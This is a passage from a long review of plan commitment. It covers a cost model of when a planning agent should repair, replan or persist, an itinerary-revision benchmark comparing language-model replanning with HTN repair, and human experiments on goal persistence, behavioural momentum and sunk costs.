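The agent may know that something has gone wrong without knowing how much. Suppose σ is 0 and the damage is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. If the agent doesn't check, it should replan, which loses 3, because repair would lose about 3.5 on average. If it checks first, it repairs the lighter damage and replans after the heavier, for an average loss of about 2.3. Checking is therefore worth about 0.7, by the same reasoning as the rule for valuing deliberation in planning programs. If the damage is either 0.5 or 0.8, checking is worth nothing, because the agent should replan in both cases. Tewari defends the common practice of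 always replanning on this basis, and it makes sense where damage is predictably deep and a new plan is worth making.

A stability price can also remove the agent's reason to check how bad the damage is. At a price of 0.25, the agent should repair whether the damage is 0.2 or 0.5, so it gains nothing by finding out which.

### Tolerating a poor fit

In the cases so far, the plan has stopped working and the agent must act. Many disruptions only make a plan worse, as when roadworks add ten minutes to the courier's round without closing any road. Tewari's result about commitment hysteresis applies to cases like this: an agent should put up with a small misfit when every revision costs something.

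A two-period example shows exactly how much misfit an agent should tolerate before revising its plan. Suppose any revision loses the agent 3 points but removes the misfit. If nothing else will go wrong, revising now saves two periods of misfit, so the agent should tolerate a loss of up to 1.5 points per period. If another disruption is certain to spoil the plan before the second period, revising now saves only one period of misfit, so the limit rises to 3 points. If the probability of another disruption is p, the limit is 3 / (2 − p), which is 2 points when p is one half.

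Tewari has not proved this effect for plans that continue indefinitely, but in numerical solutions for 22 of 25 sets of assumptions, more frequent disruptions widened the range of misfit that an agent should tolerate. Frequent change favours persistence when it would soon ruin a new plan too, as in Tewari's model, where each disruption spoils whatever plan the agent has, including one it has just made. It favours revision when looking again can reveal a better option, as in Tileworld, where an agent could avoid a wasted trip or find a nearer hole. Kinny and Georgeff found that agents there did better to reconsider often when the world changed very fast.

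The form of the switching cost also matters. If the courier needs her dispatcher's approval for every change to her round, however small, getting approval is as much trouble for a repair as for a new plan. The requirement therefore discourages her from changing the round at all, without favoring repairs over new plans.

Repairs can also make later changes harder. Tewari assumes that each one adds to a "patch debt", an upkeep cost that lasts until the agent makes a fresh plan. Suppose a repair costs 1, replanning costs 4, and each patch costs another 0.2 per period. With ten periods left and no further disruptions expected, a first repair costs 1 + 2 = 3, which is less than replanning. If the plan already has one patch, another repair costs 1 + 4 = 5, including upkeep on both patches, so the agent should replan. As patches build up, the agent should also tolerate less misfit before it revises.

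The argument depends on the debt growing. A repair that simplified the plan could reduce the debt, and if the debt from extra patches levelled off early enough, the agent might do best to keep patching forever.

The model shows which responses would be best under certain assumptions. Tewari ran no new experiments on agents and chose the baseline numbers instead of estimating them, so the thresholds of 0.32 and 0.65 don't show where a real agent should switch. Numerical checks at about 1.6 million points found no violations of the static results, which supports the mathematics but not the assumptions. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of investments the author may hold.

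### Three ways to revise a holiday

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, provide evidence on some of these assumptions. They took travel itineraries that a customer had supposedly accepted, then made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. In 375 cases with one disruption, the program could still meet the customer's request. In another 125, the loss of a required hotel made this impossible, and the right response was to say so. A further 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all of them could be solved.

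The comparison covered three methods. In the first, a language model extracted the customer's requirements, and a constraint solver called Z3 built a new itinerary without trying to preserve the old one. The second used IPyHOPPER, which belongs to the family of methods in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025). These methods treat a plan as a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks. IPyHOPPER replaces the part of the hierarchy around the failed action, and tries a larger part if that doesn't work. In the third, a language model edited the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items.

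With one disruption, replanning with the model Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 485 of the 500 cases and IPyHOPPER in 484. Gemini's successful plans averaged 6.6 changes and kept 65% of the original bookings and activities, while IPyHOPPER's averaged one change and kept 93%. The gap was about the same in the 346 cases that both repaired, so it was not simply a result of the methods succeeding on different trips.

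When there were several disruptions, replanning with Gemini succeeded in 93% of cases, compared with 89% for IPyHOPPER. Replanning with the other two language models succeeded in 85.5% and 84% of cases. Direct editing succeeded in 67% to 75.5%, depending on the model. Yuan and colleagues conclude that no strategy was best on every measure.

Their averages allow a rough estimate of how much each change would have to cost to make repair the better choice. In the cases with several disruptions, successful replanning with Gemini made 9.07 changes on average and IPyHOPPER 2.23. Suppose a valid trip is worth £1,000, a failed revision is worth nothing, and each change costs the traveller £s. The expected values are then:

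- Replanning: 0.93 × (1,000 − 9.07s)
- IPyHOPPER: 0.89 × (1,000 − 2.23s)

IPyHOPPER does better if s is above about £6. Having to pay a cancellation fee or call one's travelling companions to change a booking easily outweighs a four-point advantage in success.

These results support Tewari's assumption that repair changes less of a plan than replanning does, but give less support to the assumption that slight damage takes little work to repair. Direct editing usually changed one item, but it used about 17 to 24 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) as replanning with the same model. With Gemini, direct editing took 14 seconds on average and replanning took 5. Tewari acknowledges that the work a language model does to repair a plan may hardly depend on how much damage there is. If repair also takes more work than replanning, an agent whose plan nobody relies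 on has no reason to repair even slight damage. IPyHOPPER, which used no language model, typically took about 2 seconds, but with several disruptions it reached the five-minute time limit in 12 of 200 cases.

Tewari also points out that replanning outperformed IPyHOPPER only with several disruptions and the strongest language model, which is what the model predicts if several disruptions mean deeper damage. This supports the model only weakly. Tewari matched the benchmark's results to regions of the model by judgement, without fitting any numbers. Yuan and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to the number of disruptions, because they used different itineraries for different combinations of disruptions and didn't match them for difficulty. The methods also differed in more than how much of the plan they reopened.

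The benchmark also doesn't test whether agents persist for too long, because each disruption made the old itinerary unworkable and keeping it unchanged was never a good answer. The impossible requests come closest to testing whether agents give up when they should. IPyHOPPER recognised all 125 as impossible, while replanning with DeepSeek V4 Flash recognised 85 and direct editing with Qwen 3.8 Flash only 60.

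### If a new plan cost nothing

As language models make planning easier, c_P falls, which weakens one reason to repair a plan rather than replace it. Tewari proves that if replanning is free and σ is 0, an agent for which a new plan is better than giving up should replan after any damage. With σ at 0.25, the baseline agent should still repair up to about 0.48 of its plan. Tewari concludes that if replanning were free, an agent's only reason to keep its plan would be that other people or programs rely on it, and recommends that designers charge an agent for each change it makes.

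The conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because V is the value of the best plan from where the agent is now, and a new plan can have the same destination as the old one. If the courier could replan at every mile at no cost, she would still choose A once she was close to it, without giving weight to her earlier choice.

The conclusion also depends on how the model counts the losses from changing plans. Suppose the courier has loaded her van in the order of her deliveries, so that changing the order would mean unpacking it. That is a good reason to keep the order, even though nobody else relies on it. Tewari's model can count the unpacking as part of a new plan's value, V. A planner could count the clerk's wasted loading bay in V too, and then even other people's reliance would not need to be counted separately. In the model, reliance ends up as the only reason to keep a plan because Tewari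 counts it separately. There is a practical case for doing so, since a planner can find out how the van is loaded more easily than what other people have arranged around its plan.

Even if computing a new plan is free, the new plan may fail. Tewari extends the model by giving replanning a probability of success. Suppose free replanning fails one time in ten, the agent then gives up for a payoff of 20, and repair always works. With V at 40 and σ at 0, the risk of failure lowers the average payoff of replanning by 2, so the agent should repair damage up to about 0.24 of the original plan, although nobody relies on that plan.

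The model also assumes that a planner can tell which plan is better. Suppose A and B are each worth 10 and start out equally far away, and after a mile towards A the courier would lose 0.5 by turning round. A planner whose estimates are sometimes wrong by 1 may now rate B higher, and a mile later rate A higher. If she turned round each time, she would waste fuel. She could avoid these turns by changing course only when the new plan looked better by more than 1. That margin is a commitment bonus, and the planner's errors would justify it even if nobody else relied on her. However, it would also sometimes keep her on the road to A when B was slightly better.

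## How choosing a goal changes attention and value

A planning program gives its current plan a commitment bonus only if a programmer builds one in. People seem to become attached to a goal as soon as they choose it, before they have spent anything on it or made any progress. Choosing a goal might make it more attractive to people, or it might reduce their attention to everything else. Several recent experiments help distinguish these effects.

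### Before anything is invested

In *Because I want to*, Chu and Schulz (2022) asked 56 adults to help the characters in four short stories. In one story, some kittens were hungry and others were lost. Helping either group meant doing a dull task such as clicking a button, and one group always needed more work than the other, for example 20 clicks instead of 5. Twenty-nine adults saw both tasks before choosing whom to help. The other 27 chose first, then learned that the characters they had picked needed the longer task, but they could still switch.

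The adults who saw the tasks first chose the longer one about 29% of the time, while those who had already chosen kept to it 72% of the time. Interim results were similar, at 29% and 70%, for 42 children aged four to six who helped by copying easy or hard drawings. All the children had shown beforehand that they could tell which drawings were harder.

Sunk costs can't explain this, since nobody had started the work. Nor can the effort of comparing the options, since comparing 5 clicks with 20 takes almost no thought. Chu and Schulz suggest that a goal is rewarding as soon as people adopt it, because it guides what they do and think about next. On this view, people by default don't reconsider a goal unless it becomes pointless or very burdensome.

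To test this, they sometimes told people right after the choice that somebody had already helped those characters. A new group of 41 adults then kept to the longer task 43% of the time, compared with 71% when the problem remained. For 21 children, the figures were 50% and 75%. A general reluctance to change one's answer would have affected both cases equally, so it can't be the whole explanation. But many people still did the longer task for characters who no longer needed help, so some persistence remained even after the goal had lost its point.

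The main comparison probably exaggerates the effect of choosing. Chu and Schulz designed each pair of characters to be equally appealing on average, but one person may still care more about lost kittens and another about hungry ones. The longer task always went with the characters people had preferred if they chose first, but only half the time for the others.

Suppose that in 57% of cases a person cares enough about one group to do the longer task for it, and that choosing has no effect of its own. People who choose first would then keep to the longer task 57% of the time. People who see the tasks first would choose it half as often, about 29% of the time, which matches what they did. Preference could therefore explain up to about two-thirds of the difference between these two sets of people. The remaining 13 to 15 percentage points could be chance in samples this small.

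### Two restaurants on a grid

Cheng et al. avoided this problem by using goals that nobody had a reason to prefer. Fifty students moved a figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants equally far from the starting point. They were told to arrive in as few steps as possible and earned extra pay for doing so. They also knew that at each step, random drift had a 10% chance of pushing the figure off course.

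In the tenth and last round, the push was deliberate. As soon as a student stepped towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program moved the figure one square in the opposite direction. If both restaurants had been eight steps away, the one the student had headed for was now nine steps away and the other seven.

Thirty-five of the 50 students (70%) still went to the restaurant they had first headed for. Cheng et al. ran the same task with a program that chooses each move to maximise expected reward and keeps no record of where it was heading. In 50 simulations, the program never went to the restaurant it had first headed for. In earlier rounds, random pushes sometimes left the figure equally far from both restaurants. In those cases, the students kept to their first destination 30 times out of 41, and the program did so 26 times out of 52.

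Students who carried on took two unnecessary steps. The program is a useful standard for counting extra steps, but it doesn't show why the students carried on, because it works out the best move for every square before it starts and never has to replan. A student might have liked the chosen restaurant more, wanted to avoid the effort of replanning, or not looked at the map again.

The students who took longest to show where they were going were the most likely to persist. Cheng et al. take this to mean that longer deliberation produces firmer commitment. This is only a correlation, and those students had also taken more steps before the push.

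### Closing off the alternatives

People also give up options when keeping them has no downside. In another experiment by Cheng et al., 20 students came to crossroads where two paths were equally short. One path led to only one restaurant, while the other kept both within reach. The reward-maximising program assigned the two paths equal value. Students chose the path to only one restaurant 86% of the time if they had taken four steps before the crossroads, and 80% of the time if they had taken six. Cheng et al. call this self-binding, after Ulysses, who had himself tied to a mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens.

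Participants didn't show this preference at the start of a journey. In a second version with 61 people online, they chose the closed path 64% of the time when they reached the crossroads after four steps, but only 34% of the time when they reached it immediately. Some participants played on maps with the same barriers but slightly different restaurant positions, which kept both paths open. They showed no preference at either point, so the shape of the crossroads didn't cause the preference.

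People avoided the closed path at the start but preferred it later. Cheng et al. suggest that people keep their options open until they have had time to decide, and then commit themselves. Saving effort could explain the later preference, because someone on the closed path has only one restaurant left to think about, but it would also have given people a reason to choose that path at the start.

People may also settle on a distant goal before reaching a nearer one. Twenty students collected dots on a screen that always showed two. Whenever they reached one, it disappeared and a new one appeared elsewhere. When the old dot and the new one were equally far away, the students chose the old one about 57% of the time. When one dot was five steps further away than the other, they chose the further dot in 17% of trials if it was the old one, but in only 4% if it was the new one.

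Cheng et al. conclude that the students had already planned to go to the remaining dot next. The students also set off towards old dots about 50 milliseconds sooner. However, the old dot had been on the screen for longer, so they may have gone to it partly because they already knew where it was. That alone would not explain why they walked five extra steps.

### Time to think, and other people in the room

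If people persist because they haven't reconsidered, giving them time to reconsider should make them persist less. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, added a pause after each push on the restaurant grid. Without a pause, 35 of 50 people kept to their original restaurant after the deliberate push. With a pause of two or five seconds, 6 of 20 people did so at each length.

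A two-second wait shouldn't make a restaurant less attractive, so much of the persistence without a pause probably came from not reconsidering in time. But the pause also interrupted a run of key presses, so some people may have persisted without it only because they were already moving. The 30% who persisted despite the pause may have had a true commitment bonus, or they may not have used the time to think. These were interim results from small groups, and a result of 6 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 50%.

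Having others present had the opposite effect. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues ran the restaurant task in four settings, with 50 people in each.

| Setting | Kept to the original restaurant after the push |
|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| Alongside a program they believed was another player | 88% |
| Alongside a real player | 92% |
| With someone in the room reading a book | 86% |

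The person with the book was not playing and had been told not to watch. In the rounds with random pushes, people in that setting wasted no more steps than solitary players, so distraction is an unlikely explanation. Cheng and colleagues propose that people treat sticking to a goal as something others approve of, perhaps because it makes a person easier to predict and work with. If so, the presence of others may make continuing more valuable even when nobody is relying on the plan.

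The size of this effect depends on the comparison group. In the earlier experiment, 70% of people persisted when alone, and the difference between that and the 86% who persisted with the reader is borderline significant (p = 0.054). In the two solitary groups combined, 63 of 100 people persisted, and 86% is still clearly higher.

The players also gave up restaurants to avoid sharing them with the program, even though Cheng and colleagues had told them that sharing was allowed. The two ended up at different restaurants in 70% of rounds. When a player and the program set off for the same restaurant at the same moment, the player kept to that choice only 77% of the time, compared with about 97% when one of the two had moved first. Many of these players would not change course to save two steps, but some would do so to stay out of another player's way, so their persistence was not simply an inability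 to change plans.

### The fishing nets

Both restaurants offered the same reward, and a wrong choice wasted only a couple of steps. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) used a longer task in which switching could bring a large gain. Thirty people filled fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish, and earned a reward only when a net was full. On each turn, the screen showed how much of each was on offer. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched lost everything in it. Most offers changed gradually, but each had a 10% chance per turn of a large jump up or down. The number of turns was limited, so filling nets slowly meant earning fewer rewards.

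Suppose a net can hold 120 units and already contains 60 of crab. Each turn offers 10 units of crab or 15 of octopus, and neither offer is expected to change. Filling the net with crab takes six more turns, while starting again with octopus takes eight, so the player should continue with crab.

Two events could make switching worthwhile. If crab falls to 5 units a turn, the crab net takes twelve turns, four more than an octopus net. If octopus instead rises to 60 units a turn, an octopus net takes two turns, four fewer than the crab net. Holton and colleagues call the pressure from a failing goal "frustration" and the pressure from an improving alternative "temptation".

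To measure over-persistence, Holton and colleagues needed to know when switching was the right choice. They built a model that simulates many possible series of future offers, using the true rules by which offers change, and picks whichever good should fill the net soonest on average. This model described people's choices better than simpler rules did, but people consistently switched only at a larger advantage than the model required. The researchers defined a person's persistence bias as the advantage at which she was equally likely to switch or stay. If she switched half the time when switching would save two turns, her bias would be two turns.

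A test for excessive persistence needs to measure the drawbacks of switching separately, and this comes close to doing so. The model already includes the loss of the net's contents, so that loss can't explain the bias. It doesn't include the mental effort of switching, or the margin that a player who often misjudges offers might sensibly want before switching.

The bias grew as the net filled. It was also fairly stable across sessions, so it seems to reflect a lasting difference between people.

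### What people stop noticing

The same 30 people later played again outside the scanner, with a memory test before every decision. The symbols for crab, octopus and fish flashed up in random places, and players had to click where each had been. Holton and colleagues told the players that their answers would not affect the offers.

Players located the symbol of the good they were collecting faster and more accurately than the symbols of the other two goods. The longer they had been collecting it, the more accurately they located its symbol, while their accuracy for the other two didn't change. Their attention therefore narrowed only in relative terms, since they became no worse at noticing the alternatives.

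People whose memory favoured their current goal more strongly also had a larger persistence bias (a rank correlation of 0.50). Holton and colleagues measured the two in separate sessions, so a passing mood can't easily explain the link. But the correlation doesn't show which came first. Attending to crab might make a player keep collecting it, or valuing crab more might draw her attention to it. Cheng and colleagues cite a related finding by Zhai and others (2024) that children who committed more firmly to a future goal also had better control of their attention.

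The players' choices give better evidence about the cause. As a net filled, frustration and temptation both had less effect on whether players switched, but the effect of temptation faded more. Near the end of a net, players were more likely to respond to their own goal getting worse than to a comparable improvement in an alternative.

A fixed commitment bonus would not produce this difference. In the inequality for the two depots, the courier keeps A when V(A) + b ≥ V(B) − c. Whatever the size of b, a loss of 4 units in A's value brings her as close to switching as a gain of 4 in B's. A larger bonus makes her slower to respond to both changes. To explain why one kind of change loses its effect sooner, the model must treat information about the two goals differently, as selective attention would.

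Holton and colleagues found that, between decisions, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked how full the net was more strongly than activity elsewhere in the brain. Several areas towards the back of the brain tracked progress while people were deciding, but most did not do so between decisions. People whose vmPFC tracked progress more strongly between decisions had more goal-directed attention and larger persistence biases.

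Imaging can't show whether this activity causes persistence, so Holton and colleagues also gave the task to 26 patients with brain lesions. Patients with damage to the same part of the vmPFC were less committed to their current goal and performed better as a result. This is stronger evidence that the region contributes to commitment, though patients with different injuries can differ in other ways. Their better performance also suggests that the usual margin was too large for this task.

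Besides affecting attachment to a goal, the damage may have changed how patients compared the offers, which could have contributed to the result. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a review of the brain circuits behind goal-directed behaviour, links the vmPFC to both choosing and pursuing goals. One part of the region may help to put very different options on a common scale.

### Why stubbornness might be useful

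Keeping to a chosen goal can lose people points in a laboratory task but may still serve them well elsewhere. Holton and colleagues propose in their 2025 review that it saves people thought, protects them from distraction and motivates them.

Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne has less to think about at the supermarket because she can ignore the ingredients for other dishes. This explanation fits the effect of the pause on the restaurant grid and the link between attention and persistence in the net task. The review also describes an experiment in which people tended to choose a goal based on what had been rewarding before, then planned carefully how to reach it. They therefore did the most demanding kind of planning for only one goal.

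But saving thought can't be the only benefit. If the shop has run out of lasagne sheets, she may drive to another one across town instead of cooking something else. That takes new planning, and changing the recipe might have been simpler. In Chu and Schulz's stories there was also hardly any thought to save.

Goals may also protect people from passing temptations. Someone who plans to cook may change her mind as she walks past a takeaway, because people often give too much weight to nearby rewards. If her goal keeps her from noticing the takeaway, she doesn't have to resist it, which is what philosophers who defend not reconsidering a resolution would recommend. The review cites a study in which people who were prompted to think about studying took longer to recognise a tempting word such as "basketball". This supports the idea that a goal can suppress thoughts of its rivals, but it doesn't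 show that the goal helps people resist the temptation itself.

The net task shows a disadvantage of this protection. The offers people neglected were often improvements, and someone who has stopped paying attention to alternatives can't tell an improvement from a distraction.

Goals can motivate people when there is little outside reward. A child may spend half an hour building a tower of blocks, then knock it down as soon as it is finished. The review also borrows the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's example of people who may take up a sport for exercise or company but want to win during a match. Trying to score gives a player something definite to do at each moment, which the goal of being healthy does not. On this account, choosing a goal adds a true commitment bonus. It can also lead people astray, as when a player keeps trying to win long after the match has stopped being good for her health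 or friendships.

The evidence for this third benefit is the weakest and consists largely of everyday examples. Chu and Schulz's results seem to support it most directly, but people's existing preferences may explain much of what they found.

The three explanations make different predictions. If commitment saves thought, people should commit more firmly when they have many alternatives or can't easily get information about them. If it protects them from temptation, they should commit more firmly when they expect to be tempted. If it supplies motivation, they should be more committed to climbing a mountain than to satisfying hunger, because the value of the climb is more abstract. Holton and colleagues leave open whether people adjust their commitment in these ways.

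### Two phases or a threshold

A simple way to get these benefits is to stop evaluating alternatives after choosing a goal. Psychologists call models that work this way "Rubicon" models, after the river Julius Caesar crossed when he committed himself to civil war. In the first phase, a person compares possible goals. In the second, she thinks only about how to achieve the one she chose. She can still change the means, for example by driving to another shop for lasagne sheets.

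These models easily explain why people persist, but less easily how anyone gives up. A person who never re-evaluates her goal will keep pursuing it even when it is clearly failing, so something outside the second phase has to return her to the first.

Holton and colleagues suggest that people might monitor the current goal against a threshold, such as the rate of progress they expect or the average reward they have had in the past. Similar models describe well how animals decide when to leave a patch of food. In these models, an animal moves on when it is finding less than the average it remembers for the area, so it doesn't need to know what every other patch holds.

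In the net example, suppose the player sets a threshold of 8 units a turn and looks at the other offers only when her own falls below it. The table shows what the player would do under each method after the two changes, each of which makes switching better by four turns.

| Method | Crab falls from 10 to 5 | Octopus rises from 15 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all offers every turn | Switches | Switches |
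| Two phases, with no way back | Continues | Continues |
| Monitor the current goal | Looks again and switches | Continues |

People's behaviour doesn't match any row exactly. They responded to both kinds of change, so they were still evaluating alternatives to some extent. Near the end of a net they behaved more like someone monitoring the current goal, though even frustration had less effect by then. A gradual shift of attention towards the goal fits this pattern better than a sudden change between phases. With a gradual shift, people could still notice an alternative if it improved enough.

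The best method depends on how hard it is to learn about alternatives. In the net task, all the offers were on the screen, so a player who ignored octopus saved very little effort and could lose several turns. If she had to sail to another bay to see how much octopus was there, checking every turn would take too long, and she might do better to watch only her own catch.

A threshold responds to trouble with the current goal, whereas the override that Bratman and colleagues designed could respond to a good alternative. If the courier monitored only her current goal, she would reconsider if depot A cut its payment below what a delivery usually earned her, but she would drive on even if B doubled its payment.

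## How progress and past investment add to persistence

In the fishing-net task, people became more reluctant to switch as a net filled, but switching emptied the net, so they also had more to lose. Aenugu and O'Doherty removed that loss by designing a game in which players could leave a goal half finished and return to it later with their progress intact.

### Seven tokens of a kind

Players collected cat, hat and car tokens, earning 10 points for every set of seven of one kind and nothing for an unfinished set. In each round, a player turned over a card for one of the three kinds and got either a token of that kind or nothing. The odds changed after every block of 30 rounds, and so did the most plentiful kind. In some blocks, for example, cards for one kind gave a token 80% of the time and cards for the other two did so 20% of the time. Players saw a message when each new block began, but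 had to find out for themselves which kind was now the most plentiful.

A player might therefore have five cat tokens just as cats became scarce. Players chose the set nearest completion more often than the most plentiful kind when the two differed, whatever the odds. The further ahead that set was, the more they preferred it.

Some of these choices make sense for a player who wants her points soon. The average number of rounds needed to finish a set is the number of tokens still missing divided by the chance of getting one each round. If she has five cats and a 20% chance of another each round, she needs 2 / 0.2 = 10 more rounds on average. If she also has two hats and an 80% chance of another, she needs 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 rounds to finish the hats, so she should collect hats. With six cats, she needs 5 rounds to finish the cats and should do that instead.

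Aenugu and O'Doherty built a program that looks ahead in this way and gives less weight to later points. In about 40% of rounds, the program chose a set other than the most advanced one, and in those rounds players picked the most advanced set more often than the program's choice.

The program used the true odds in this comparison, whereas players had to learn them. But players chose the plentiful kind less often even than a version of the program that also had to learn the odds, and this was true even in the second half of each block. In another version of the game, 67 players were told at the start of a block what the two odds were (for example, 80 and 20), but not which kind had which. They did better, but still not as well as the program.

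A simple reluctance to switch can't explain the pattern either. Players left the set that would probably be completed first more readily than they left the most advanced one, and they often returned to the most advanced set after leaving it.

### When to finish first

A player who cares only about her total at the end of the game has less reason to finish a set early than the waiting times suggest. She keeps her tokens, and each one counts as a seventh of a set no matter when she gets it. Suppose she has six cats and no hats, and her chance of getting a token each round is 20% if she tries for a cat and 80% if she tries for a hat. The last cat will take her five rounds on average, and she could collect about four hats in that time. If she waits until the chance of a cat is back up to 80%, she could get the last one in little more than one round on average. Finishing the cats now brings her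 10 points sooner but leaves her about three tokens behind.

Near the end of the game, finishing the current set first can be the better choice. With five rounds left, a player who has six cats and a 20% chance of another each round has a 67% chance of completing the set. If she pursues hats instead, with two in hand and an 80% chance each round, she needs one in every round, and her chance is 33%. Finishing first also makes sense when the odds are equal, because it brings some points earlier and loses nothing. The same is true when leaving would destroy the progress, as it did with the nets.

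### A value that builds with progress

Aenugu and O'Doherty explain the players' behaviour with a model in which a goal's value depends on the progress made towards it. The value of a set is

Q = v × m + a.

Here m is the fraction of the set already collected, v is a learned weight that stands for the speed of progress, and a is a base value that the goal has even with no tokens. After a round spent on that goal, the model calculates a prediction error,

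δ = γQ′ − Q,

where Q′ is the goal's value at its new level of progress, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. It then updates the two learned quantities:

v becomes v + αδm, and a becomes a + αδ.

The learning rate α sets how far each round changes them, and m is the progress before the round. Aenugu and O'Doherty started v at 0.5 and a at 0.1. With α at 0.4 and γ at 0.95, three successful rounds and a miss give these values:

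| Round | Result | m afterwards | δ | v | a | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | Token | 1/7 | 0.063 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.197 |
| 2 | Token | 2/7 | 0.058 | 0.503 | 0.148 | 0.292 |
| 3 | Token | 3/7 | 0.054 | 0.509 | 0.170 | 0.388 |
| 4 | Nothing | 3/7 | −0.019 | 0.506 | 0.162 | 0.379 |

Each token adds almost 0.1 to the value of the set, but the miss takes away less than 0.01. At these settings, it would take 29 misses in a row to halve the value that the set had after round 3, and a block lasts only 30 rounds. If hats have just become plentiful and the player has none, their value is still 0.1, so the model usually continues with cats. The weight v hardly changes in the example, so most of the growth in value comes from m, the progress.

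The model turns these values into choices by comparing the current goal with the best alternative. It also includes a fixed switching cost and a habit term that grows each time the player chooses the same goal. Aenugu and O'Doherty fitted all three to a player's choices, so they could estimate separately some of what the courier's inequality combined in b + c. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the model's equations describe the way players choose.

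The researchers compared the momentum model with three rivals. One assumed that players look ahead but learn the odds imperfectly, another that they look ahead but also prefer progress, and the last that they track which kind is yielding rewards and tend to stay with it. The momentum model predicted players' choices best, including choices not used to fit the models. It described 72% of players better than the reward-tracking model did. This fell to 58% when players knew the type of block they were in, and the other 42% scored higher in the game.

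The two forward-looking models also reproduced the main patterns reasonably well. Every set needed seven tokens, so the fraction done and the number still needed always changed together. A further experiment with 39 players separated these two measures by making a complete set four cats, six hats or eight cars. Someone with two cats and six cars needs two more tokens to complete either set, but has half of the cats and three-quarters of the cars.

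When fitted to the players' choices, the purely forward-looking model favoured cats whatever the odds, because a set of four is never far from completion. The players did not always favour cats, and the momentum model matched their choices more closely, though it did not reproduce their tendency to avoid hats in one condition. This suggests that people respond to the fraction of a goal they have completed as well as to how much is left. The sample was small, and no model matched the players exactly.

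Caltech's *What Makes Us Persist Toward Long-Term Goals?* quotes Aenugu as calling a calculation based on momentum "nearly as good" as looking ahead, while requiring much less computation. In the simulations, that was true when the odds changed gradually. When they changed abruptly, as they did in the game, the momentum calculation did worse because it kept assigning a high value to a goal that was no longer rewarding.

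### Momentum in animal learning

In 1983, Nevin and colleagues borrowed the idea of momentum from physics to describe learned behaviour in animals. In behavioural momentum theory, the rate of a response, such as a pigeon pecking a lit key for food, corresponds to velocity. Mass corresponds to the response's resistance to change, which is how well it holds up when conditions change, for instance when the pigeon is fed beforehand.

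Suppose a pigeon pecks 60 times a minute under a red light and 40 times under a green one, and after a meal the rates fall to 30 and 32. The pigeon pecked faster under red, but its pecking was more resistant to change under green, where it stayed at 80% of its earlier rate. Aenugu and O'Doherty write that a longer history of reward and a higher current rate of reward both make behaviour more persistent.

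This kind of persistence depends on a response having been rewarded before in a particular situation, and the pigeon needn't have chosen a goal to show it. The courier, by contrast, can be committed to depot A on her first day, before she has been paid for any delivery, and will still go there if she has to take an unfamiliar road. The token game partly guarded against the pigeon's kind of persistence by giving each kind of token two cards and showing one of them at random. A player pursuing cats might have to choose a basket in one round and a mat in the next, so attachment to one picture would not have been enough to keep them pursuing cats.

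### Money already spent

Players in the token game could always use their tokens later, which limited the role of sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer (1985) ran a more direct test, a field experiment described in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. They sold season tickets to the first 60 customers at a university theatre, randomly charging some the full $15 and giving others $2 or $7 off. They then counted the tickets each customer used, leaving out six people who had bought as couples.

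| Paid | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Because the prices were random, the three groups should have liked the theatre equally. Those who had paid more came more often, but only in the first half of the season, and Arkes and Blumer concluded that they did so to avoid wasting their money.

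The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The first-half differences were statistically significant only because Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which count an effect in only one direction. People who had paid $13 and people who had paid $8 used almost exactly the same number of tickets. If the amount spent made people attend, that $5 difference should have mattered more than the $2 difference between $15 and $13. Perhaps getting any discount made the plays seem less valuable.

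Their questionnaires raise a similar problem. In one, people imagined having bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and expecting to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of the 61 who answered, 33 chose the $100 trip. But when both trips were free prizes, 44 of 86 still chose the one worth $100. Nobody had spent anything on those trips, so people may have taken the price as a sign of quality.

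In a cleaner case, 89 people imagined they had bought two identical TV dinners, one for $3 and the other for $5, and could eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. The price already paid was the only visible reason to prefer either. However, the participants had nothing at stake in this imaginary choice.

More recent studies have used real effort and larger samples. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery, then let them exchange it for one that was better in every respect. 23% kept the one they had earned. About a third of this came from the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated experiments by Soman, using 821 American participants and methods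 that had been reviewed in advance. Their first experiment confirmed Soman's finding that money already spent affects people differently from time already spent. Soman had found a weaker effect for time, which suggests that the courier's wasted fuel might influence her more than her wasted morning.

### Responsibility for a failing investment

People may also persist because stopping would mean admitting they were wrong. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested this with 240 business students in an investment exercise, varying whether students were personally responsible for an earlier investment and whether it had gone well or badly. Arkes and Blumer report that students who felt responsible for a failed decision put more money into the same option than students whose decision had succeeded.

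Staw called this escalation of commitment. The usual explanation, which Davis and Bobko (1986) summarise, is self-justification, meaning that people who feel responsible for a setback invest more to defend their earlier decision.

Attempts to repeat Staw's result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 people, who put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's replication entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* also lists a 2022 study with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support in a preregistered test. The effect of responsibility may be real, but it isn't reliable enough to explain persistence in general.

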